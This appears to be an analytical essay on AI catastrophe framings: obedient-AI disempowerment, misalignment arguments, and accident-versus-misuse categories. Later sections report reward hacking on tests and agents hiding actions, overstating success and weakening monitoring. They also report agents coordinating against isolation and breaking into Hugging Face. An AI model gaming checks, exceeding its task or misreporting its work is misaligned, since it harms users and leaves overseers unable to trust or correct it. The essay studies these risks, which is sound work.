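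He also argued that alignment is a matter of degree. If a system preserved 99.99% of what its owner wanted at each of a million steps, and the losses multiplied, practically nothing would be left at the end. This is a good reason not to treat "almost aligned" as "aligned", but the calculation assumes that nobody corrects the system along the way, and a human-directed AI would accept corrections.

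In a 2020 research agenda, Critch and David Krueger listed several types of risk, including unsafe development races, economic displacement, and human enfeeblement, in which people lose abilities because AI does things for them. They treated these as social conditions that make someone more likely to deploy an AI that humanity can neither stop nor survive. The conditions can arise with obedient AI, but the resulting catastrophe involves a system that people can no longer correct.

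AI safety researchers make a related distinction between active and passive loss of control. In the active kind, an AI works to escape or weaken human control. In the passive kind, people hand over so many decisions that they no longer exercise control, even though the AI does nothing to stop them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how passive loss of control might happen. People first use AI for emails and paperwork, and then the pace of work rises until only more AI can keep up. People lose the skills to run things themselves, and eventually they would lose their livelihoods if they switched the systems off.

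Competition and dependence can make stopping an AI too damaging for anyone to do it, even if the AI has no goals of its own and wouldn't resist. But people could still give it different instructions while it kept running. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. If so, passive loss of control over AI would be a catastrophe only if people also lost control over those things.

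| Scenario | Does it work with obedient AI? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety race | Yes | A serious danger that safety work would have prevented |
| Kulveit and colleagues' disempowerment | Mostly | Competition strong enough to dictate what owners order |
| Kasirzadeh's collapse | Yes | Malicious users in her example, and some reason why recovery fails |
| Christiano, first part | Only in a weaker form | Some reason why bad targets become permanent |
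| Christiano, second part | No | AI that seeks influence for itself |
| Critch's original production web | No | Companies that resist their owners |
| Critch's revised version | Yes, at first | Boards that can't agree to slow down |
| Passive loss of control | Yes | Dependence that people can't safely reduce or redirect |
| Active loss of control | No | AI that undermines human control |

### Could people refuse?

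The scenarios that pass the test still need an explanation of why people would let them happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accuses both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. of treating people as onlookers. He points out that they describe many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow the process down. He thinks this makes their accounts too deterministic, as though technology developed by itself and society merely received it.

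Jedlička can point to many cases of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička thinks that the skilled professionals whose jobs are now at risk may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects countries to take different paths. Welfare states in the European Union may cushion workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. Disempowerment would then vary between countries and might not be worldwide.

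Kulveit and colleagues give some reasons why resistance might fail. Strikes and protests would lose much of their force, as they would under a dictator with obedient AI. If some countries accept slower growth to protect human influence, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least say. Even Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

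Both sides could be right about different periods. Workers and voters have a lot of power while institutions still need them, and much less once AI has almost completely replaced them. The outcome would depend on whether they recognise the danger early enough, which is difficult if wages rise first. Kulveit and colleagues also think that people can still intervene, and they propose human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. So they disagree with Jedlička mostly about how likely people are to act.

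He also expects resistance to divide society into groups that depend on AI and groups that it has harmed, possibly leading to serious conflict. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social upheaval that people bring about because they *expect* transformative AI. This makes it less likely that people will lose power gradually and quietly, but it adds another way for things to go badly.

Poverty may be the easiest part of the harm to prevent. Chin models how automation could leave people unable to afford to survive, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come after automation, by making sure people's needs are met. A society rich enough to automate everything could presumably afford this. It is harder to know whether people would keep enough influence to insist on it.

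### Would obedient advisers warn us?

One objection is that if AI does what people want, they can ask it whether they are losing control and how to avoid it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection when *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025. He doubted that such a failure was plausible if developers could easily align each AI with its designers' intentions. He directly disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues, who say that aligning individual systems is not enough.

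Good advice would help people who didn't understand what was happening, such as Christiano's deceived investors, but it wouldn't necessarily end a race. In the two-lab example, both labs can know every number and still choose to move fast. An adviser might correctly tell each lab that slowing down alone would achieve little.

People might also stop questioning an AI system's advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence as this happens, and that its answers affect how quickly it happens. Checking before release that no single answer can do much harm would therefore miss this gradual growth in influence. An obedient adviser would not exploit its users' trust, but its mistakes would become more dangerous because users would be less likely to catch them.

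AI could help people reach agreements as well as warn them. It might draft treaties, check that rivals keep them and find compromises that people have overlooked. Kosoy suggested that aligned AI systems could take over much of the work of designing AI that cooperates. Critch thought this kind of bargaining needed its own research, because companies already have strong reasons to make AI obey them but much weaker reasons to make it cooperate well with competitors.

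A lot then depends on how much efficiency an economy loses by continuing to serve people. Christiano thinks the loss would be very small. Critch agrees about the long run but expects companies that ignore human values to gain a large advantage early on. Suppose two countries start with equally large economies. One spends nothing on human welfare and grows by 30% a year, while the other supports its people and grows by 29%. After 50 years the first economy is about one and a half times as large as the second. If supporting people reduced growth by five percentage points instead of one, it would be seven times as large. The second country could probably defend itself against the smaller lead but might struggle against the larger one. No one knows which case is closer to the truth, but if Christiano is right, competition alone is unlikely to force people out.

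### Are the mechanisms too vague?

Another objection is that such stories would fit any important technology. Dafoe himself used the combustion engine as an example of structural risk, since it contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change without any one person being to blame. Humanity has survived these harms, serious as they were, so anyone who makes this argument about AI has to explain why the outcome would be worse.

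Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest, whereas AI might replace people in nearly all work, including the new jobs that automation creates. If so, AI would remove a protection that survived every earlier technology, the need for human labor. The argument is much weaker if people remain necessary for some large and valuable part of the work.

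The strength of the competitive pressure is harder to judge. Ngo pointed out that the largest technology companies have enormous cash reserves, and that governments regulate finance, medicine and education heavily to prevent much smaller harms. Police forces and ministries often survive for decades without being efficient. Such institutions could choose to keep people in charge and still survive. The pressure is probably strongest among a few closely matched AI companies and between hostile states.

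*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) tries to make structural risk more precise by dividing it into pre-existing social conditions, features of the AI systems, and harmful feedback loops. Kilian proposes mapping these causes and studying them with simulations and strategy games. Kasirzadeh also calls for simulations and for ways to detect when society is becoming dangerously fragile. These are sensible research plans, but we can't yet use them to judge how likely a catastrophe is.

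Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as labour's share of income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much democratic procedures affect policy. If AI became able to do most jobs and labour's share stayed near 60%, the economic part of their argument would be much weaker. A steep fall would support it, but researchers would still need to find out who had gained the influence that workers lost. If it had gone to a few shareholders, the danger would be concentrated human power. If competition also left those shareholders no real choice, that would be much better evidence for gradual disempowerment.

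## The view that the misalignment argument still stands

Many AI safety researchers never gave up the original misalignment argument. They accept that people might misuse AI and that competition might leave people powerless, but they expect the greatest danger to come from AI with goals of its own. The charge of justification drift doesn't apply to them, because their reasons have stayed the same. They also doubt that AI will be kept to the purposes people give it. Companies have strong incentives to build agents that act on their own, and training can give those agents goals that nobody chose.

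### Carlsmith's version without a sudden jump

In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, answers the charge that the arguments have shifted. He agrees that some have, in some places, but says that for him and various others he knows, the basic thrust has been "pretty constant". In that argument, advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad, they might have reason to disempower people. He doesn't think the argument ever depended on a sudden jump in capability.

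His own version has six steps, with a deadline of 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands what power over people would allow it to do, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use it.
3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build a flawed version that people still want to use.
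4. Some flawed systems do seek power, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers practically all of humanity.
6. This is an existential catastrophe.

The fifth step of Carlsmith's argument counts the power-seeking of all the systems together, so no single system has to become far more capable than the rest. He gave the six steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. These multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Anyone who now regards the first two steps as certain and keeps his original figures for the rest also gets about 10%.

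This partly supports Adamczewski, who thought Bostrom needed the jump to conclude that catastrophe was *likely*. Carlsmith argues without the jump but reaches a weaker conclusion. A 10% chance that humanity permanently loses control is still an extraordinary risk, and he calls even his first estimate disturbing. Like Garfinkel's account, his footnote describes only his own reasons. It shows that some people's reasons have stayed the same, but others in the field may have changed theirs.

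Carlsmith also treats power-seeking separately from ordinary accidents, because a capable agent with bad objectives would work against the people trying to fix the problem. Radioactive contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it up.

### The second species argument

Richard Ngo listed six arguments in 2019, but in a note he added later, he describes four of them as facets of a single argument. The four, which do not include misuse, are the three arguments about AI with the wrong goals and the one about humans becoming only the second most intelligent species on earth.

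Ngo set out the combined argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Humans control the world more than any other species because intelligence lets them develop technology and organise complex societies. If they build AIs that are much better at these things and don't want to obey, humanity may become the second most powerful "species" and lose the ability to shape its future. Ngo defends this in four steps: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; these AIs will be autonomous agents with large, long-term goals; the goals will by default conflict with what people want; and the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

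Ngo, who defends the argument, was most confident in its first step, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second, in each case assuming that the earlier steps hold. The second step is the premise about goals, so anyone who imagines transformative AI without goals of its own is rejecting the step he trusted least. He worried that he had relied too much on thinking of AIs as if they were people, but found this hard to avoid because humans succeeded through their drive to survive and thrive as well as their intelligence. Predicting what a very intelligent system will do requires asking what would lead it to do anything.

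Carlsmith calls the comparison between species the most succinct argument for AI risk but "very far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, for instance, but have never controlled what happens to mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people can control a good deal about how they train AI.

Ngo didn't think arguments about other risks could replace his core argument. He accepted that people might use AI to develop weapons and that it might concentrate economic power, but wrote that there had been little in-depth work on how structural changes could cause long-term harm. Until there was more, he was inclined to give such arguments little credence. Garfinkel had made almost the same complaint about the newer arguments, but he took it as a reason to doubt the whole case rather than to rely on the older part, as Ngo did.

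### Yudkowsky and Soares

The most uncompromising recent statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its central thesis that if any group anywhere builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on earth will die. According to this thesis, that would happen even if the group meant well.

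*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the idea that humans will direct AI. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that developers grow AIs instead of crafting them. Developers set up a training process and take what comes out, so they can't get a docile tool just by wanting one. Their example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem. Neither Anthropic nor the users had asked it to cheat, and some users reported that it hid the cheating from them.

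*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that the argument is partly right but doesn't justify so much confidence. In one of its hopeful scenarios, developers first build AI that is roughly as capable as people and as trustworthy as the best of them, then use it to align its more powerful successors. This plan needs time, but *The Problem* argues that AI probably won't stay long at the level of the best human scientists before moving well beyond the human range.

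However, the plan may not need AI that wants exactly what people want. According to *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, much of the safety could come from AIs that, whatever long-term outcomes they favour, reject opportunities to go rogue as an honest person rejects a bribe. An AI that reliably did this would accept correction, so it would count as human-directed even if training had given it some odd preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that current methods will almost certainly fail to produce even this kind of AI, and evidence that a model cheats on tests is far from enough to establish that.

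### Why tools might become agents

The oldest version of the claim that human direction won't last concerns tools. About a decade before companies began selling AI agents, Karnofsky suggested that very capable AI might work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the answer. Karnofsky thought a tool like this could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, and that it should be the default picture of advanced AI.

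Bostrom replied in *Superintelligence* that a tool could be dangerous too. Software that searches widely enough for a solution may find a plan that its users never imagined and would not want, and a powerful search may itself involve a lot of planning. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of a user who asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. The user can still reject the plan if the tool's summary makes clear what it involves.

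In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that users will mostly let AIs act without human approval. The first reason is speed. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, no improvement in the AI can make the whole process more than twice as fast. The person's share of the time also grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI needs nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person needs one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves 10% of the time. If the AI later needs only one second, the person accounts for more than 98% of the time, and removing them makes the process 61 times as fast.

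People working with AI may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", human players worked with chess programs and at first chose most of the moves. As the programs improved, the humans did less, and from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and when to look something up. It can also do whatever a tool can do by taking no other actions. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it learns when acting doesn't help.

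Events have supported the prediction that the market would favour agents. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that by 2025 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI were all promoting them. But Gwern's arguments support only the move from tools to agents, and an agent may have delegated goals. One that trades shares all day without supervision and stops when its owner tells it to is still human-directed. Very few of the customers who want AI that doesn't need watching also want it to ignore them, so the market should favour obedient agents, at least where buyers can tell which ones are obedient, which becomes harder once nobody checks the individual decisions.

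Drexler also accepts agents in his reply, as services with bounded tasks. For large decisions, several systems could propose plans, others could criticise them, and people could choose. Gwern's arithmetic has much less force here, because a government deciding whether to build a power station that will take eight years loses little by thinking for another week. The arithmetic has the most force in trading, computer security and combat, where seconds matter and mistakes are among the most dangerous.

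### How training can produce unwanted goals

The argument relies on a claim about training to explain why agents would be disobedient. Ngo gives two reasons to expect unwanted goals. First, pursuing goals helps a system succeed in many training environments, so training reinforces this behaviour. Second, the goals a system learns there may generalise into larger ones. His earlier list used evolution as an illustration. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans care about many other things and often use contraception.

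The way companies train agents gives a more concrete reason. They often reward an agent when its work passes an automatic check, and some agents find a way to pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured this by giving 22 leading models 23 hacking exercises. In each, the model had to find a secret string, called a flag, by breaking into a system. Models often searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the files that ran the test. On average, they passed 41.5% of the time but solved the exercise honestly only 26.1% of the time.

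More than a third of the passes therefore involved cheating. If a developer trained a model on these exercises and rewarded every pass, the same share of the rewards would initially go to cheating. Training would strengthen whatever had led the model to cheat, even though the developer only wanted it to get better at hacking.

It is less clear what the model would learn. It might learn a trick that works only on this kind of test. It might learn to do whatever passes the current check, which is a goal of sorts but one that ends with the task. Or it might come to pursue high scores in general and treat people who correct it as an obstacle. Only the last would give the model a lasting reason to resist people. There is some evidence that cheating can spread beyond the original tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) mentions research that Anthropic published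 in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, agrees that agents with bad goals could cause a catastrophe. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would be highly intelligent but have no goals and very little ability to act.

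Scientist AI would have two main parts, one to generate theories that might explain the available data and another to use those theories to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty, so when several theories fit the data, the system would report probabilities instead of relying on a single theory. It would also try to explain what people write instead of imitating it. If a website praises a medicine, a system that imitates people might repeat the praise. Scientist AI would consider the possible reasons someone wrote it, only one of which is that the medicine works.

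Bengio and his co-authors want scientists to use Scientist AI in their work, including work on AI safety. They also want it to monitor AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if the probability was too high.

They acknowledge that people could still misuse an AI without goals. A system that explains nature very well could help someone design a weapon, and without goals it has no reason to refuse. Its owner could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and having another program carry out the answer. This removes most of the protection Karnofsky saw in separating calculation from action.

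If Bengio's Scientist AI worked, engineers could deliberately build very capable AI without independent goals, which would answer the claim that such AI is impossible. Misuse would then be one of the main risks left. The design is a weaker answer to the claim that such AI won't last, because it would have to compete with agents, and Gwern's arguments suggest that many companies would choose the agents.

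### How well current agents keep to their instructions

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing figures on how often agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a reward-hacking test that puts each of 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times, as Faisal explains. A model cheats if it tampers with the scoring, meets its target in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, a user asked for more free space in a storage area shared by several teams. An agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

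| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures are uncertain, and the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in all 25. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it sells private ones to AI developers.

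The differences between models are far too large to be noise. They count against the idea that current training methods inevitably produce agents that cheat a lot, since the cheating rate of Anthropic's models fell by about ten percentage points between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. But some companies have released agents that cheat in more than half of their runs. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the worry that such models will behave badly when more is at stake.

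Other tests have found cheating in nearly every model. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute study cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online in another British safety evaluation that summer.

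Misconduct seems to be rarer in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, used an AI judge to examine about 8,600 real programming sessions. In the public part of the data, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and seriously overstated their success in 1.8%. Some falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Transluce's own sessions had almost no serious cases. Even 1.9% is a lot for such heavily used software, since an agent that completed 1,000 sessions a day would seriously weaken oversight in about 19 of them.

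Still, an agent that cheats on a task doesn't necessarily have a goal of its own, which would have to last beyond the task and survive correction. Kouremetis tested something close to correction by telling models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to.

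There is some evidence that cheating can carry over from one task to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 70% cheated when they moved to a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. An agent could reasonably conclude from an accepted cheat that nobody minded, but that explains less well why most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected".

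In the most serious cases, an AI agent disobeys its user and hides it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped and hid it. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine checks could have caught all the cases. METR collected most of them in early 2026 and warns that companies may have missed or withheld worse ones.

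According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), even the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to understand how an automatic scorer worked. Their behaviour was alarming, but that goal is very small. None of these results shows an agent protecting a large ambition of its own from one task to the next. But good behaviour is also weak evidence that an AI has no such ambition, because an AI waiting for its chance to take over would try to pass the tests.

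### Misalignment and the other risks together

If the defenders of the original argument are right, transformative AI that pursues only human purposes might be just a thought experiment, useful for finding out which arguments depend on the premise that AI has goals of its own but a poor guide to what will happen. Or such AI might exist only during a temporary phase, when AI is powerful enough to transform society but not capable enough to resist correction. Misuse would matter a great deal during that phase, particularly if somebody used AI to seize power. But learning to handle obedient AI would not prepare a government for later AI that could resist correction.

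The other risks would add to misalignment instead of replacing it. If misaligned AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and everything else had an independent 5% chance, the total would be 14.5%. In practice the risks would not be independent. Carlsmith lists competition and the number of organisations building AI among the factors that affect whether people deploy dangerous systems. Somebody planning a coup might also put a flawed AI in charge of an army because they were too impatient to test it.

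Defenders of the original argument still have to show that AI systems will develop goals of their own, and the evidence from current agents supports only part of that premise. Training clearly produces behavior that nobody asked for. Ngo was least sure in 2020 about whether it will also produce goals that survive correction in much more capable systems, and cheating rates can't settle that question.

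## The view that the categories should be given up

Most of the writers discussed so far use categories such as accident and misuse, if only to say which risk is largest. David Krueger, who wrote the 2020 research agenda with Critch, thinks that dividing risks into accident and misuse hides who is responsible for them. Richard Ngo thinks it will matter less and less whether a person misuses an AI or the AI misbehaves by itself.

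### Does "accident" excuse people?

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because other people would bear much of the harm, and he thinks this happens by default with any unregulated technology of this kind. He objects to "accident" because it makes the disaster sound unpredictable, when the people involved should have known better and some almost certainly did, and to "misuse" because it suggests that someone set out to destroy the world. He argues that hardly anyone wants that, but many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

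Krueger also worries that the word "accident" leads people to conclude that AI developers just need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

He uses "structural" without implying that AI stays under control. He points out that even Yudkowsky's doom scenarios are full of developers racing each other and teams talking themselves into cutting corners. So someone who starts to call the danger structural hasn't necessarily given up the premise that AI will have goals of its own, and more talk of structural risk is poor evidence of justification drift.

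Several people disagreed in the comments on Krueger's post. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. Someone who drives with their eyes closed for a dare and crashes into a shop has had an accident, but nobody would think them innocent. President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point.

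Fields differ in how they use the word "accident". One commenter reported that road safety specialists are dropping it because it seems to excuse drivers. Another pointed out that in aviation it covers any unplanned loss, whoever was at fault.

Byrnes and another commenter, Rob Bensinger, also defended the distinction behind the words. An AI might kill everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on, or because they wanted it to. Byrnes finds that newcomers tend to assume he means the second case, even after he has told them many times that he means the first. Bensinger classifies cases by whether the developers intended the bad outcome. If someone tried to become a dictator using an AI they couldn't control, he would count the result as an accident, since their wishes would make no difference to it.

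Bensinger also disliked a proposal to speak of "recklessness" instead, because AI researchers might examine their own feelings, find nothing reckless and decide that the risk was low. He thought it more useful to look at the properties of the AI.

Byrnes and Bensinger are right that we need some way to separate intended outcomes from unintended ones, because without it we can't state the original misalignment argument. But Krueger later explained that he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and the replies don't answer that. For example, a developer who knowingly accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe fits neither category well, because they don't want the catastrophe but know it could happen.

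### The legal scale

A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests filling this gap with a legal scale that grades people by what they wanted and what they knew. For example, the scale could be applied to a case in which a company's AI agent knocks out a hospital's computers.

| Level | State of mind | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The company wants the harm | It sends the agent to attack the hospital |
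| Oblique intent | It knows the harm will follow as a side effect | It attacks a rival's data centre, knowing that the hospital depends on it |
| Recklessness | It knows there is a chance of harm | Its tests show that the agent sometimes breaks into other networks, and it releases the agent anyway |
| Negligence | It should know there is a chance of harm | It skips the tests that would have shown this |
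| Accident | Nobody could expect it to know | It tests thoroughly, and the agent fails in a way no expert foresaw |

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's accident category covers the last three rows, which differ greatly in how much blame they involve. They can also differ in legal consequences because, as the online law journal Just Security explains, a crime usually requires a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or recklessness.

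The same kind of event can also move up the scale as people learn more. The first developer whose agent escapes from a test may have had no reason to expect it, but by the tenth escape every developer has reason to expect one.

However, the scale rates people's conduct, so we can't use it to tell whether an AI has goals of its own. A company can be equally reckless with a simple tool and with an AI that wants to take over. The scale also largely leaves out incentives, which may push every company in an industry towards the same recklessness.

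### One category for people and AI

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk he called a provocation, Ngo (2024) proposes to stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment. A criminal uses an AI tool one step at a time, but can give an AI agent a goal and leave it to work. The agent may then do just what it would have done if it had chosen the goal itself, so the two cases differ only in where the goal came from. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 was already partly like this, since people made only a few of the decisions.

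Ngo argues that the technical work overlaps too. Developers need to monitor both what AI systems do and what users ask them to do, and they can use many of the same tools for both. A model might be secretly waiting to pursue its own goals, or somebody might have trained it to act against its users when given a signal. In both cases, researchers look for rare inputs that make the model suddenly behave very differently.

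Ngo thinks that, for governments, the size of the actor often matters more than whether a person or an AI is in charge. If terrorists are the main people likely to build biological weapons with AI, restricting open-weight models looks sensible. If states are the main threat, they will have capable AI regardless of the rules, and open models might help everyone else defend themselves. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a single server is a very different problem from one that runs throughout a major military.

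Ngo therefore proposes a single category, the *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. It might be a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. The humans or the AIs might be in charge, or nobody might know which. He hopes this will stop AI safety from splitting into one camp that fears small actors and the spread of AI, and another that fears large actors and the concentration of AI.

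If Ngo is right, it matters less whether someone has conceded the original argument. A person who once feared that AI would seize power, and now fears that a politician will seize power with AI's help, still fears a misaligned coalition. They have changed their mind only about who leads it, and many of the precautions they favoured still make sense.

Their estimate of the risk should still change. Suppose they once gave an AI-led takeover a 10% chance and a human-led one an independent 5% chance, or 14.5% in total. If they then decide that AI won't have goals of its own, the total should fall to about 5%, perhaps a little more because obedient AI is more useful to a would-be dictator. Someone who had only estimated the chance of a takeover by "a misaligned coalition" could easily leave the figure at 14.5%. The merged category makes justification drift look harmless and also makes it harder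 to notice.

It also obscures whom to deter. The threat of prison may stop a general from planning a coup, but we have little reason to expect it to stop an AI with strange goals. The AI's developers would have to retrain it or shut it down. Detecting a secretly loyal robot army may be much the same task as detecting a disobedient one, but the authorities would then need to know whether a general was responsible and should be arrested.

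Whether obedience is good or bad also depends on who leads the coalition. Making AI obey its developers addresses the fear that it will act for itself, but people who fear the developers want it to be able to refuse. An engineer deciding how a model should respond to an illegal order from the chief executive has to settle the question of who is in charge.

*Alignment is not all you need* outlines a view on which the old categories call for quite different work, because malfunctions mostly go away as AI becomes more competent, existing measures against crimes such as bioterrorism can handle most misuse, and misalignment remains a hard research problem. This is probably too simple, especially for misuse by the leaders of a state. But anyone who accepts even part of it has a reason to keep the categories separate when deciding what to fund.

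The idea of a misaligned coalition can't replace every category, because some dangers involve no attempt to grab power. An AI can burn out a power line by mistake, and the company boards in Critch's revised story lose control while acting legally.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit known flaws in software. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated what followed. The instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that it would fail if it used anything else. The test's designers estimate that they had unintentionally made 30 to 40% of the tasks impossible to complete that way.

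OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were involved, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

No person told the agents to do this. METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that most had several motives. Ninety-seven were interested in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few held back for ethical reasons, but one reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. In about 1,300 records of agents' work, METR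 found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human.

These findings have limits. There was far too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and found mistakes in its work. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

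OpenAI wanted the agents to stay inside the test, but it had received some warnings that they might not. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that a paper about the test, published in May with co-authors from OpenAI, had described agents looking for weaknesses outside their assigned target. In that study GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 didn't count because it had used a flaw other than the assigned one. In early July 2026 heavy activity by agents caused an outage at OpenAI. The company paused some evaluations, fixed a weakness and approved a restart on July 7. By the next day new agents were exchanging messages again.

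Two lawsuits blame OpenAI for the Hugging Face break-in. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, filed one of them in September. The group alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in either knowingly or through "willful blindness".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, because its culture put growth ahead of safety. He also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has yet to test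 these allegations.

### Where the schemes disagree

| Scheme | Where the break-in belongs | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, perhaps with structural causes | The agents knew they were breaking the rules |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs or organisational risks | Both the agents and the company could be the immediate cause |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | OpenAI's own conduct also mattered |
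| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | The agents worked skilfully towards a goal |
| Krueger | A structural risk involving recklessness | One company might have prevented this attack |
| Ngo | Misaligned coalition, loosely | It had no human members and mainly wanted a test result |
| Legal scale | Negligence or recklessness by OpenAI | The scale leaves out what the agents wanted |

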